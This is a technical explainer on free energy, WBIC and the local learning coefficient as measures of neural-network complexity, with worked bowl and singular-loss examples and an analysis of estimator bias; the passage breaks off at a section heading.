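# What free energy methods from chemistry teach about measuring the complexity of neural networks

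## Free energy, low-loss volume and the learning coefficient

The free energy of a trained neural network measures how much of the space around its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fits the data about as well as the trained weights do. The free energy is low when this low-loss volume is large, meaning the weights can change a lot without hurting performance. When every weight needs a precise value, the volume is tiny and specifying the solution takes more information. In that sense, a network with tightly constrained weights is more complex than one whose weights can vary more freely, even if both have the same number of weights and make the same predictions.

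Counting weights is a simple way to measure complexity, but it works badly for neural networks. Engineers can delete many of a network's weights, or train a much smaller network to imitate it, with little loss in performance. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) take this as evidence that the information in a trained network is largely independent of its parameter count, and they turn to free energy instead.

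The term "free energy" comes from statistical mechanics. A molecule's free energy in a given state determines how much of its time the molecule spends there, so chemists have worked for decades on computing free energies by simulation. Statisticians call the same quantity the negative log marginal likelihood, or negative log evidence, and use it to choose between models.

### From loss to free energy

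A network's d weights can be written as a point w in d-dimensional space. The loss L_n(w) is the average negative log likelihood over n training examples, where the negative log likelihood of an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct output. The cross-entropy loss of language models has this form, and so does squared error if the noise is Gaussian.

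Bayesian statistics starts from a prior φ(w), a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and reweights it by how well each w fits. With an extra factor β on the total loss, the result is the tempered posterior:

p_β(w) = φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)) dw.

The factor β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the data have no influence, so the distribution is the prior. At β = 1 it is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and as β grows it concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss. Z(β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and the free energy is F(β) = −log Z(β). F on its own means F(1).

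The same mathematics describes a physical system in contact with a heat bath. Sumio Watanabe founded the branch of statistics on which most of this subject is based, and his *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) shows how the terms used in physics and statistics correspond. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) extends the correspondence to entropy and heat capacity.

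| Chemistry | Bayesian learning | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the atoms | Weights of the network | w |
| Energy | Total loss on the training set | nL_n(w) |
| Inverse temperature | Factor on the total loss | β |
| Boltzmann distribution | Tempered posterior | p_β(w) |
| Partition function | Marginal likelihood, or evidence (at β = 1) | Z |
| Free energy | Negative log evidence (at β = 1) | F |
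| Entropy | Minus the divergence of posterior from prior | −KL |
| Basin | Region of weights around one minimum | neighbourhood of w* |

Authors use different conventions for the free energy, which can change its value by orders of magnitude. Watanabe divides the free energy by β, as physicists do. LaMont and Wiggins divide it by the sample size n, which they treat as the inverse temperature.

The entropy row needs a word. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution has moved from another, here how far the data have pulled the posterior away from the prior. Taking logarithms in the definition of p_β and averaging gives an exact identity:

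F(β) = nβ·E_β[L_n] + KL(p_β ‖ φ),

where E_β is the average over the tempered posterior. Free energy is therefore a sum of two costs, one for fitting the data imperfectly and one for the information needed to single out the weights that fit. A solution with slightly worse loss can win on the total if it is much easier to find.

We want the free energy of the basin around w*, the weights that training produced, rather than of every network the architecture could express. The integral Z splits into a sum over regions, and each region's share of the sum is its posterior probability. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that the probability of sampling weights from a particular minimum is proportional to the evidence for that minimum. A network therefore has a local free energy, which is minus the log of the integral over its neighbourhood.

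In theory that neighbourhood is a small ball. A hard wall is awkward for a sampling algorithm, so Lau and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian tether, a prior centred on the trained weights:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The tether strength γ sets how strongly the Gaussian pulls the weights toward w*. Without the loss term, the weights have a standard deviation of 1/√γ around w* in every direction. (*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) omits the factor ½, so γ = 1 in its notation is γ = 2 here.) If the Gaussian integrates to one, then F(0) = 0. If the loss at w* is also zero, e^(−F(β)) is roughly the fraction of the Gaussian's mass on low-loss weights.

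### How the volume shrinks

Free energy is related to V(ε), the volume of weights near w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. The loss here is the population loss L(w), which is averaged over the whole data distribution rather than just the n examples in hand. Specifying a solution takes −log₂(V(ε)/V₀) bits, where V₀ is the volume of the whole neighbourhood, so a smaller V(ε) means more bits.

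For a textbook model such as linear regression, the loss near the minimum is a quadratic bowl, and V(ε) is the volume of an ellipsoid. Each axis length is proportional to √ε, so V(ε) = cε^(d/2). The constant c is proportional to 1/√(det H), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how steep the bowl is in each direction.

Models like this are called regular. In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predictions change as the weights move, has no zero directions at any setting of the weights. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks are singular because different weights can give the same predictions. For example, a ReLU neuron passes on its input when positive and outputs zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing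 weights doesn't change what the network computes. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet calls this kind of symmetry boring, since every network has it. He is more interested in the fact that different solutions to the same problem can have different amounts of freedom, and that the posterior trades that freedom against loss.

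Where a direction is flat, the Hessian's determinant is zero and the ellipsoid formula breaks. Watanabe found the law that replaces it. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, or the local learning coefficient (LLC) when the volume is restricted to the neighbourhood of one w*. It is always a rational number. The multiplicity m is a positive integer. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and halving the tolerance ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Murfet's rule of thumb is that if the loss near the minimum is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. If there are ten variables but only eight appear in the sum, λ is 4 rather than 5.

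Lau and colleagues illustrate the law with two losses on a plane. For one of them, w₁² + w₂², the low-loss set is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, which is the regular value d/2.

For w₁²w₂⁴ the low-loss set is a cross. The loss vanishes along both axes, so points far from the centre still count as long as they stay close to one of them. Restrict the weights to the square from −1 to 1 on each side. At a given w₂, the condition is |w₁| < √ε/w₂², which the whole width of the square satisfies once |w₂| drops below ε^(1/4). Integrating over w₂ gives the fraction of the square inside the tolerance:

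2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2).

For small ε the ε^(1/4) term dominates, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the cross still covers about 2% of the square, while the disc covers less than a hundred-millionth of it.

Watanabe lists rules that give both answers without integration. For terms in separate variables, the exponent of a sum is the sum of the terms' exponents, and the exponent of a product is the smallest of them. Since w² has exponent 1/2 and w⁴ has exponent 1/4, the disc has exponent 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the cross has exponent min(1/2, 1/4) = 1/4. The multiplicity comes from ties for the smallest exponent in a product. For w₁²w₂², both factors have exponent 1/2, and the fraction of the square is √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The general theorem rests on Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a result in algebraic geometry which guarantees that a change of variables can turn any analytic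 loss into products of powers like these.

It takes one more integral to get from volume to free energy. Suppose the prior is flat near w* and m = 1, and for the moment ignore the difference between training loss and population loss. Sort the weights by how far their loss exceeds the minimum. Then

Z = e^(−nL(w*)) ∫ e^(−nε) dV(ε) = e^(−nL(w*)) · cΓ(λ+1) · n^(−λ),

where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to fractions. Taking minus the logarithm gives a loss term, a term λ log n, and a constant. Watanabe proved that the expansion survives when the loss comes from a finite random sample:

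F = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows.

One of the proof's assumptions, relatively finite variance, is that the spread of the log likelihood ratio between the best weights and any others stays within a fixed multiple of its average. This holds when some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

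The expansion implies that, among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lowest λ. As the amount of data increases, differences in loss matter more relative to differences in λ, because n grows much faster than log n. Suppose one solution has a λ lower by 50 and a loss higher by 0.001. This simpler solution has the lower free energy until 0.001·n exceeds 50·log n, at about n = 670,000. The posterior then jumps to the more accurate and more complex solution. Watanabe calls such jumps phase transitions.

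All this is a theorem about Bayesian learning. Practitioners train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small batches of data, and no one has proved that the same tradeoff between λ and loss holds for SGD. Murfet, whose group has done much to apply the theory to deep learning, says that extending the result to SGD is not rigorously justified and treats it as something to test.

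### A bowl in a thousand dimensions

It is hard to tell whether a method for computing free energy works on real networks, because we don't know the right answer, so it helps to test the method on a quadratic bowl, where we do. Suppose the bowl has d = 1,000 directions, each contributing ½κw² to the loss with curvature κ = 0.01. The minimum w* is at the origin, where the loss is zero. Suppose also that there are n = 10⁶ examples and a tether of strength γ = 1.

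Because the loss is a sum over directions, Z is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian integrals. Each is

√(γ/2π) ∫ exp(−½(nβκ + γ)w²) dw = √(γ / (γ + nβκ)).

Taking minus the logarithm and adding up the thousand directions gives the exact free energy:

F(β) = ½ Σ log(1 + nβκ/γ) = 500 · log(1 + 10⁴β).

At β = 1 this is about 4,605. The tether alone would let each weight spread with a standard deviation of 1. The data narrow that to 0.01, a factor of 100, in each of a thousand independent directions. So the posterior occupies about one part in 100^1000 of the tether's volume, and the natural logarithm of 100^1000 is about 4,605 (or 6,644 in bits). By the identity above, about 500 of the total comes from the average loss of the posterior samples, and the other 4,105 is information about where the weights are.

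The learning coefficient of the same bowl is λ = d/2 = 500, because the model is regular. The numbers 4,605 and 500 measure different properties of the same basin. They are easy to confuse, especially because most estimation methods return some other quantity.

F is an absolute log volume, so it depends on the steepness of the bowl, the width of the tether and the amount of data. Raising the curvature κ tenfold increases F to 5,756 but leaves λ at 500. λ measures only how fast the volume shrinks, so, unlike V(ε) at a fixed ε, it keeps its value under any smooth, invertible relabelling of the weights, as Lau and colleagues prove. This is an advantage because rescaling a ReLU neuron can change the curvature of the loss drastically without changing the function, which has caused problems for complexity measures built on curvature.

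Because of that invariance, λ does not reflect the constant term in the free energy, which can be large. Estimating λ for the bowl by dividing F by log n gives 4,605/13.8 = 333, a third below the true value of 500, even with a million examples and an exact free energy. The leading term λ log n is 6,908, and the remaining −2,303 is 500·log(κ/γ), which stays bounded as n grows and can therefore be ignored in the limit. When basins have very different curvatures, ranking them by free energy may give a different order from ranking them by learning coefficient.

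Then there is the slope of the free energy at a finite temperature and tether. Differentiating F with respect to log β gives

dF/d(log β) = nβ·E_β[L_n] = ½ Σ nβκ / (γ + nβκ)

when the loss at w* is zero. The first equality is general. It is why simulation can get at these quantities at all: the slope is an average of the loss over samples, and nobody has to compute a volume. The second holds for the bowl. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give it for a bowl with a different curvature in every direction and note that it equals half of an older quantity, the physicist David MacKay's effective number of well-determined parameters. Directions much steeper than γ/(nβ) count for one half each. Much flatter ones count for almost nothing.

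For the bowl at β = 1, the slope is 499.95, almost equal to λ. Increasing the tether strength γ to 10⁴ lowers the slope to exactly 250, although the network hasn't changed. The slope halves because the tether now constrains each weight as strongly as the data do. Reporting 250 as the learning coefficient would be wrong by a factor of two, even with perfect sampling.

For singular losses, the slope can approach λ slowly even without a tether. For w₁²w₂⁴ with weights uniform over the square, the volume formula gives a slope of 0.20 at nβ = 100, 0.237 at nβ = 10⁴ and 0.246 at nβ = 10⁶, while the limit λ is 0.25. The error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of nβ.

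λ also has no single correct finite-sample version. LaMont and Wiggins define a learning capacity, modelled on heat capacity, which measures how quickly predictions improve as data accumulate. It has the same large-sample limit as the slope. For a Gaussian model with K unknown means, they find that it equals K/2 divided by (1 + N₀/N)², where N is the sample size and N₀ is the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. For the tightly tethered bowl, this formula gives 125, whereas the slope is 250 and λ is 500.

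### Why interpretability researchers want these numbers

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. Much of this work is manual. Researchers pick a task, find the parts of the network that seem to carry it out, and test the guess by intervening on those parts. Ji and colleagues point out that a geometric measurement needs no such guess, and that software can repeat it for every component at every saved stage of training. The hope is that a change in λ will show when and where a mechanism forms, although it can't show what the mechanism does.

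A second motive comes from safety testing. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (Hoogland and van Wingerden, 2023) considers two models that behave the same on a set of evaluations. If they reach that behaviour by different internal routes, their complexities may differ even though their scores match. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea within a small language model. It estimates a separate coefficient for each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) and follows the heads as they take on different roles during training. By late 2026, according to Ji and colleagues, researchers had applied the LLC and related methods to language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model of 9 billion.

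A low λ doesn't mean that the network has learned something simple in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues show this with a contrived one-weight model that blends two functions, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the true function is the lookup table, the loss near the solution w = 0 grows as w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16. If it is the identity, the loss near w = 1 is quadratic, and λ = 1/2. The lookup table counts as simpler because it is easier to express in this particular model. Lau and colleagues suspect, but haven't shown, that real networks are less prone to this mismatch because their weights behave more like source code than like a dial.

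Researchers can rarely calculate λ by hand. Mathematicians have exact values for a few families of models, including deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) presents an algorithm for models with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer, and describes broadly applicable formulas for them as still largely unknown. For larger models, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling.

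The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh (2011) introduced in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. It looks almost exactly like training. Start at w*, and at each step draw a small random batch of examples, compute the average loss L_B on that batch, and update

w ← w − (η/2)·[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η·ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls the weights downhill, the tether pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them from settling. Without the noise this would be ordinary SGD with a penalty for straying from w*. With it, and with steps that shrink towards zero, the visited weights become samples from the tethered, tempered posterior. A step costs about as much as a training step, which is why the method scales when samplers that need the whole dataset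 do not. In practice researchers keep the step size fixed and run a finite number of steps. The standard convergence proofs don't cover that case for networks anyway, because they limit how fast the gradient may grow. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks with two or more layers already break the limit: with M layers the loss is a polynomial of degree 2M in the weights.

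## Estimating complexity from a single temperature

Simulation can measure the slope of the free energy at any temperature, and the free energy is the integral of that slope from β = 0 to β = 1. Watanabe found a temperature at which the slope alone approximates this integral, which avoids sampling at many temperatures. Most LLC estimates for neural networks use this method.

### One average in place of an integral

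Start from F(β) = −log Z(β) and differentiate with respect to β. The derivative brings a factor of nL_n down from the exponent, and dividing by Z turns the integral into an average:

dF/dβ = E_β[nL_n].

The second derivative is −Var_β(nL_n), which is negative unless every setting of the weights has the same loss. So the mean energy falls steadily as β rises. Since F(0) = 0,

F = ∫₀¹ E_β[nL_n] dβ.

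This integral is the area under a falling curve on an interval of length one, so it equals the curve's average height. A continuous falling curve passes through its average height exactly once (the mean value theorem), so there is a unique temperature β* between 0 and 1 at which F = E_β*[nL_n]. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) describes β* geometrically as the temperature at which the tempered posterior is equally far, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the prior and from the ordinary posterior.

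Nothing so far is approximate, but nobody can compute β* without already knowing F. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proved that β* approaches 1/log n as the dataset grows. The volume law gives a short version of the argument. With m = 1, the integral that produced the free energy expansion works at any temperature if nβ replaces n:

F(β) ≈ nβL(w*) + λ log(nβ) + constant.

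The slope of this expression is nL(w*) + λ/β. The free energy at β = 1 is nL(w*) + λ log n, plus the constant. If we ignore the constant, the two agree at β = 1/log n. The unknown λ has dropped out, so the same temperature serves for every model. Watanabe called the result the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion:

WBIC = E_β[nL_n] at β = 1/log n.

The older Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty of (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters, which is correct only for regular models. WBIC agrees with BIC for regular models and also has the right leading terms for singular ones. Watanabe tested WBIC on linear maps from six inputs to six outputs, each built as a product of two matrices. The true map had rank 3, and the candidates had ranks from 1 to 6. WBIC picked the right rank in all 100 simulated datasets of 500 examples each.

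### What WBIC leaves out

The constant that we ignored can be large. For the thousand-dimensional bowl, the mean energy falls from five million at β = 0 to 500 at β = 1, and the area under the curve is 4,605. The mean energy equals this area at β* = 0.108. WBIC instead estimates the area by the mean energy at β = 1/log n. With a million examples, this β is 0.072 and the mean energy there is 6,898, so WBIC is 50% too high even with perfect sampling.

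The gap comes from the constant term of the free energy. When the data constrain every direction much more tightly than the tether does, WBIC is close to (d/2) log n, or 6,908. The exact F also contains ½ Σ log(κ/γ), which is −2,303 for this bowl, so

WBIC − F ≈ −½ Σ log(κ/γ).

The actual gap is 2,293 rather than 2,303, and the difference of about 10 is the tether's effect on WBIC.

The gap does not depend on n, so it is negligible in Watanabe's limit, where λ log n grows without bound. But log n grows so slowly that with 10¹² examples WBIC would still be 20% too high. The gap also has one term for each direction, so in a bowl with a million weights it would be a thousand times larger. Its sign depends on whether the curvature is below or above the tether strength, as the same bowl shows with other values of κ:

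| Curvature κ (γ = 1) | Exact F | WBIC | WBIC − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2,308 | 6,069 | +3,762 |
| 0.01 | 4,605 | 6,898 | +2,293 |
| 1 | 6,908 | 6,908 | about 0 |
| 100 | 9,210 | 6,908 | −2,303 |

The exact free energy grows fourfold from the top row to the bottom, while WBIC hardly changes. Anyone ranking these four basins by WBIC would call the last three equally complex.

WBIC is accurate when κ = γ, which means the prior carries as much information about each weight as one training example does. Statisticians call this a unit information prior. Friel and colleagues tested its effect on a simple model, the unknown mean of Gaussian data with variance 1. Here κ = 1, and γ is one over the prior variance. With 50 observations and prior variances of 10, 100 and 1,000, WBIC fell further below F as the prior widened. (They call this overestimating the evidence, because the log evidence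 is −F.) The bowl formula predicts shortfalls of about 1.2, 2.3 and 3.5. With a prior variance of 1 centred on the mean of the data, the error nearly vanished. WBIC became less accurate when the prior's centre was moved away from the data, but the tether in an LLC estimate is centred on w*.

Friel and colleagues also tested WBIC on regressions with what they call unit information priors, which should carry as much information as one observation. In a linear regression on the strength of 42 pieces of pine, WBIC gave 331.0 against an exact F of 327.2, and they suggest that the sample was too small. They also used a logistic regression to predict diabetes in 532 women. With a weak prior (γ = 0.01), WBIC gave 251.5, while the Laplace approximation, which treats the basin as a quadratic bowl, gave 257.3. Under the supposed unit information prior, WBIC and most other methods agreed to two decimal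 places, but this is weak evidence for WBIC. The covariance they print for that prior is (XᵀX)⁻¹/n, where X is the matrix of predictors, and this is smaller than the covariance of a true unit information prior by a factor of roughly n². A prior this tight hardly lets the data move the weights, so the mean energy is almost the same at every temperature and any choice of β would have worked.

Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, looks for the cause of the shortfall in a different constant. Let w₀ be the weights with the lowest population loss. Averaged over datasets,

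E[WBIC] = E[nL_n(w₀)] + λ log n − ν + terms that vanish as n grows.

ν is the singular fluctuation. Its estimate is the sum of the variances of each example's log likelihood over the tempered posterior, multiplied by β/2. Because ν is positive, WBIC on average underestimates the two leading terms, so Imai adds an estimate of ν to correct it. In a regression on the same pine data with a weaker prior, the exact F was 310.13, WBIC gave 308.09 and the corrected value was 310.10. In a second regression, where F was 301.70, the correction raised WBIC from 299.33 to 300.83. It also removed more than half of the error for a mixture of two Gaussians, a singular model, with 200 observations.

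Adding ν does not always bring WBIC closer to F, because Imai's proof concerns nL_n(w₀) + λ log n rather than F. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, F includes the same −ν as WBIC. Training fits some of the noise in the data, so the lowest training loss is below the training loss of w₀ by an average of ν/n, and both F and WBIC build on that lowest loss. The gap between F and WBIC is then −½ Σ log(κ/γ), which does not contain ν. Adding ν helps when the prior is wide enough to make WBIC too low, as in these examples. In the bowl with κ = 0.01, WBIC is already too high, so adding ν would make it worse.

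### From WBIC to the learning coefficient

Rearranging the free energy expansion gives λ ≈ (F − nL_n(w*))/log n. Lau and colleagues call this the idealized estimator. They then replace F with WBIC, computed with the Gaussian tether, because sampling can supply it. Since 1/log n is β, the result is

λ̂ = nβ(E_β[L_n] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

This is the standard LLC estimator. L_n(w*) is the reference loss, and λ̂ measures how much the loss rises on average when the weights vary around w*.

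For the bowl, λ̂ is 0.0724 × 6,898 = 499.3, against a true value of 500. Dividing the exact free energy by log n gave 333, because the free energy includes a constant term that WBIC omits. Omitting this term makes WBIC a bad estimate of F but leads to a good estimate of λ. WBIC adds no information to the loss and the LLC estimate, since by definition WBIC = nL_n(w*) + λ̂ log n, and none of the three contains the constant term.

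The estimator works only if nβ is large enough for the volume law to hold. The samples have an average excess loss of about λ/(nβ), which for the bowl is 500/72,382, or 0.007 per example. The estimate measures how volume changes near that tolerance, while λ is defined in the limit of zero tolerance. If the landscape changes shape below 0.007, the estimate won't reflect it.

The point w* also has to be a local minimum of the population loss. The estimator multiplies any error in the reference loss by nβ, so with a million examples, a reference loss that is 0.001 too high lowers λ̂ by 72. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the estimate can be negative.

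Even at a true minimum, the estimate can still be wrong if a more degenerate minimum lies nearby. Take the loss w₁²w₂⁴ at the point (0, ½). Moving along the w₂ axis leaves the loss at zero, and moving off it raises the loss by w₁²/16, so λ = 1/2. Points on the w₁ axis also have zero loss, but the loss around them grows only as w₂⁴, so λ = 1/4 there. If the neighbourhood includes these points, they dominate at large nβ and the estimate approaches 1/4. Lau and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no equally good point in the neighbourhood has a lower λ than w*.

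Finally, the samples have to stay near w*, and the Gaussian tether cannot guarantee this because its strength is fixed while the pull of lower loss grows with nβ. With γ = 1, moving a distance of 10 from w* lowers the exponent by 50. At nβ = 72,382, reducing the loss by 0.001 raises the exponent by 72. If an equally wide basin at that distance has a loss lower by 0.001, a perfect sampler will spend nearly all its time there, and the estimate will compare that basin's loss with the loss at w*. A short run that starts at w* may never find the other basin, so in practice locality depends partly on the sampler's failure to explore. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the tethered estimator recovers the LLC for suitable γ. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that the theorem they cite for the estimator requires a bounded region, so it does not cover the Gaussian tether.

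### Bias, variance and simulation noise

That theorem is Watanabe's. It allows β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀ and describes the mean energy on a random dataset:

E_β[nL_n] = nL_n(w₀) + λ/β + U_n √(λ/(2β)) + bounded terms.

U_n is a random number that depends on the dataset. It averages zero, and its variance is below 1 if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution. Subtracting nL_n(w₀) and multiplying by β gives

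λ̂ = λ + U_n √(λβ/2) + terms of order β.

The estimator is therefore asymptotically unbiased. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that its variance across datasets is at most λβ₀/(2 log n), plus smaller terms. For λ = 500, β₀ = 1 and a million examples, the leading term allows a standard deviation of up to about 4.3, less than 1% of λ. Halving that standard deviation would take 10²⁴ examples.

In many models U_n is zero. After a suitable change of coordinates, the population loss near its minimum looks like u^(2k), and the training loss differs from it by a random term proportional to u^k. When k is odd, that term has opposite signs on the two sides of the minimum and cancels in the average. Regular models have quadratic minima, where k = 1, so Watanabe finds that U_n is zero in all of them. It is also zero in his matrix-product example. For a loss like u⁴, where k = 2, the random term has the same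 sign on both sides and does not cancel.

The terms of order β bias the estimate. This is easy to overlook because "asymptotically unbiased" means only that the bias vanishes as log n goes to infinity. By Imai's formula, subtracting the loss at w₀ gives an estimate that averages λ − ν/log n. In a regular model that contains the truth, ν equals λ, so the estimate is too low by a fraction 1/log n, which is 7% with a million examples and still 5% with a billion.

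In Watanabe's matrix experiment, for example, λ is 13.5 for the rank-3 model, and the average WBIC was 71.1 above the total training loss of the true weights. Dividing 71.1 by log 500 gives an estimate of 11.4, which is 15% too low.

Nobody knows w₀ for a real network, so researchers instead subtract the loss at the trained weights, which they found using the same data. In a regular model this is better, because the trained weights' lower training loss cancels the bias. Watanabe warns against it for singular models, where the total training loss at w₀ can exceed the total at the fitted minimum by much more than d/2. Any part of that difference above ν pushes the estimate up.

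Lau and colleagues tested whether using the data twice makes the estimates less accurate. They estimated λ for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, for which exact values are known, and the estimates were no less accurate at weights found by SGD than at the true weights. But they generated the training outputs from the true network without adding noise, so the true weights had zero training loss and the trained weights had no noise to fit. The experiment is a good test of the estimator in other respects, but it could not have detected this bias.

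The bias is generally about −βν, so a smaller β (a higher temperature) reduces it. But lowering nβ also loosens the loss tolerance and gives the tether more influence. At β = 1, with w₀ as the reference, the estimate for a regular model averages zero because the bias cancels λ.

These errors remain even if the sampler is perfect and runs forever. A finite run also adds simulation noise. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) proves that β² Var_β(nL_n) converges to λ. An estimate from a single independent sample therefore has a variance of about λ, and averaging N independent samples reduces the standard deviation to √(λ/N). For the bowl, the standard deviation is 22 with one sample and 2.2 with a hundred.

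Longer runs remove simulation noise but not the variation between datasets. Error bars from several sampling runs on one dataset reflect only the simulation noise, so they can be very narrow even when the estimate is wrong. Imai drew 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes and applied a related estimator, based on the variance above, to a Gaussian mixture with λ = 0.75. As the dataset size increased from 50 to 1,000 observations, the average estimate improved from 0.835 to 0.764, but the standard deviation across datasets stayed at 0.14.

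### A count of stiff directions

On a bowl, λ̂ is exactly the slope of the free energy at β = 1/log n, so the formula for that slope also shows what the tether does to the estimate:

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβκ / (γ + nβκ).

In effect, λ̂ is half the number of directions in which the data hold the weight more tightly than the tether does. The threshold curvature is γ/(nβ) = γ log n/n, or 0.000014 for the bowl with γ = 1. A curvature of 0.01 is far above this threshold, so the estimate is 499.3. For the bowl with κ = 0.0001, the curvature is only about seven times the threshold, and the estimate falls to 439.

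An exactly flat direction adds nothing to λ or λ̂, but a nearly flat one adds ½ to λ and almost nothing to λ̂. This difference matters if a network has curvatures at many scales. Suppose the thousand directions have curvatures spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁸ to 1. The true λ is still 500. With a million examples, the estimate is 304 at γ = 1 and 241 at γ = 10, and each further tenfold increase in γ lowers it by about 60 more until the threshold nears the top of the range. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 for difficult runs, so two people following this advice could get estimates that differ by a fifth and are both well below 500.

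Arguably, 304 is the more useful number. A direction with curvature 10⁻⁸ makes no detectable difference to the fit with a million examples, so perhaps it should not count as complexity. But 304 depends on γ, β and n as well as on the network. It also lacks the invariance that made λ attractive, since rescaling the weights changes their curvatures but not the tether.

Making γ tiny is risky because it lets the samples move further from w*. Lau and colleagues also warn that a very large γ overwhelms the gradient of the loss, so the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. A practical check is to repeat the estimate at several values of γ. For the original bowl, γ = 1 gives 499.3 and γ = 10 gives 493, so the estimate is on a plateau. With the spread of curvatures above, there is no plateau until the threshold drops below 10⁻⁸.

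### A loss that converges very slowly

For a bowl-shaped loss, the error from the tether shrinks in proportion to 1/(nβ). The error can be much worse for singular losses. The simplest example is u²v², which has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity m = 2. Its low-loss region is a cross along the two axes.

With u held fixed, the loss is quadratic in v, and the integral over v gives √(γ/(γ + 2nβu²)). Once |u| is well above √(γ/(nβ)), this falls off as 1/|u|. The tether cuts off the integral over u at about 1/√γ. Integrating 1/|u| between those limits gives a logarithm, so

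Z is roughly proportional to (nβ)^(−1/2) · log(nβ/γ²).

The first factor gives λ = 1/2. The logarithm comes from the arms of the cross, which get thinner as they extend outwards but keep contributing until the tether cuts them off. Taking minus the log and differentiating with respect to log β gives a slope of about ½ − 1/log(nβ/γ²).

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, does the integral exactly, using Bessel functions. When nβ is large compared with γ², the result is

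nβ·E[u²v²] ≈ ½ − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577),

where 0.577 is Euler's constant. With γ = 1/4 the estimates are:

| nβ | Estimate (true λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 10² | 0.396 |
| 10⁴ | 0.430 |
| 10⁸ | 0.457 |

Increasing nβ from 10⁴ to 10⁸ removes less than half of the remaining error. Getting within 2% of the true value would require an nβ of about 10⁴¹. The estimate also depends on the tether strength γ, but only logarithmically. At nβ = 10⁴, it falls from 0.430 at γ = 1/4 to 0.412 at γ = 1 and 0.354 at γ = 10.

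Cai also simulated this loss at nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 1/4, with exact gradients and the true minimum loss as the reference. The tether's centre was slightly off the crossing point, which hardly changes the expected value of 0.430. Five trials averaged 0.398 with a spread of 0.042, which is consistent with 0.430 given the noise. Most of the shortfall from λ = 1/2 would remain even with perfect samples.

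Watanabe saw a milder version of this in the matrix experiment, where he estimated λ by comparing the mean energy at two temperatures. For the two models with multiplicity m = 2, the estimates averaged 14.69 and 16.53, while the true values were 15 and 17. He attributes part of the error to the multiplicity, but that cannot be the only cause, since the rank-5 model has m = 1 and its average was also low, at 15.74 against a true value of 16.

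These errors add up in a large network because they all have the same sign. For 1,000 weights arranged in 500 independent pairs, each with loss u²v², the true λ is 250, but the estimate is 219 with a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1/4. A bowl of 450 weights with κ = 0.01 has a true λ of 225, and its estimate with the same settings is just under 225. The estimator therefore ranks the bowl as more complex, although its true λ is lower.

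## Estimators that do not need a reference loss

The standard LLC estimate is nβ times the difference between the samples' average loss and the loss at w*. If w* is not a minimum, the samples' average loss can be lower than the loss at w*. The estimate is then negative, although a true learning coefficient never is. This is a practical problem because researchers want to track complexity during training, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely a minimum.

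Several estimators never use the loss at w*. They measure how the sampled loss changes with temperature, or how much it fluctuates.

### Negative estimates

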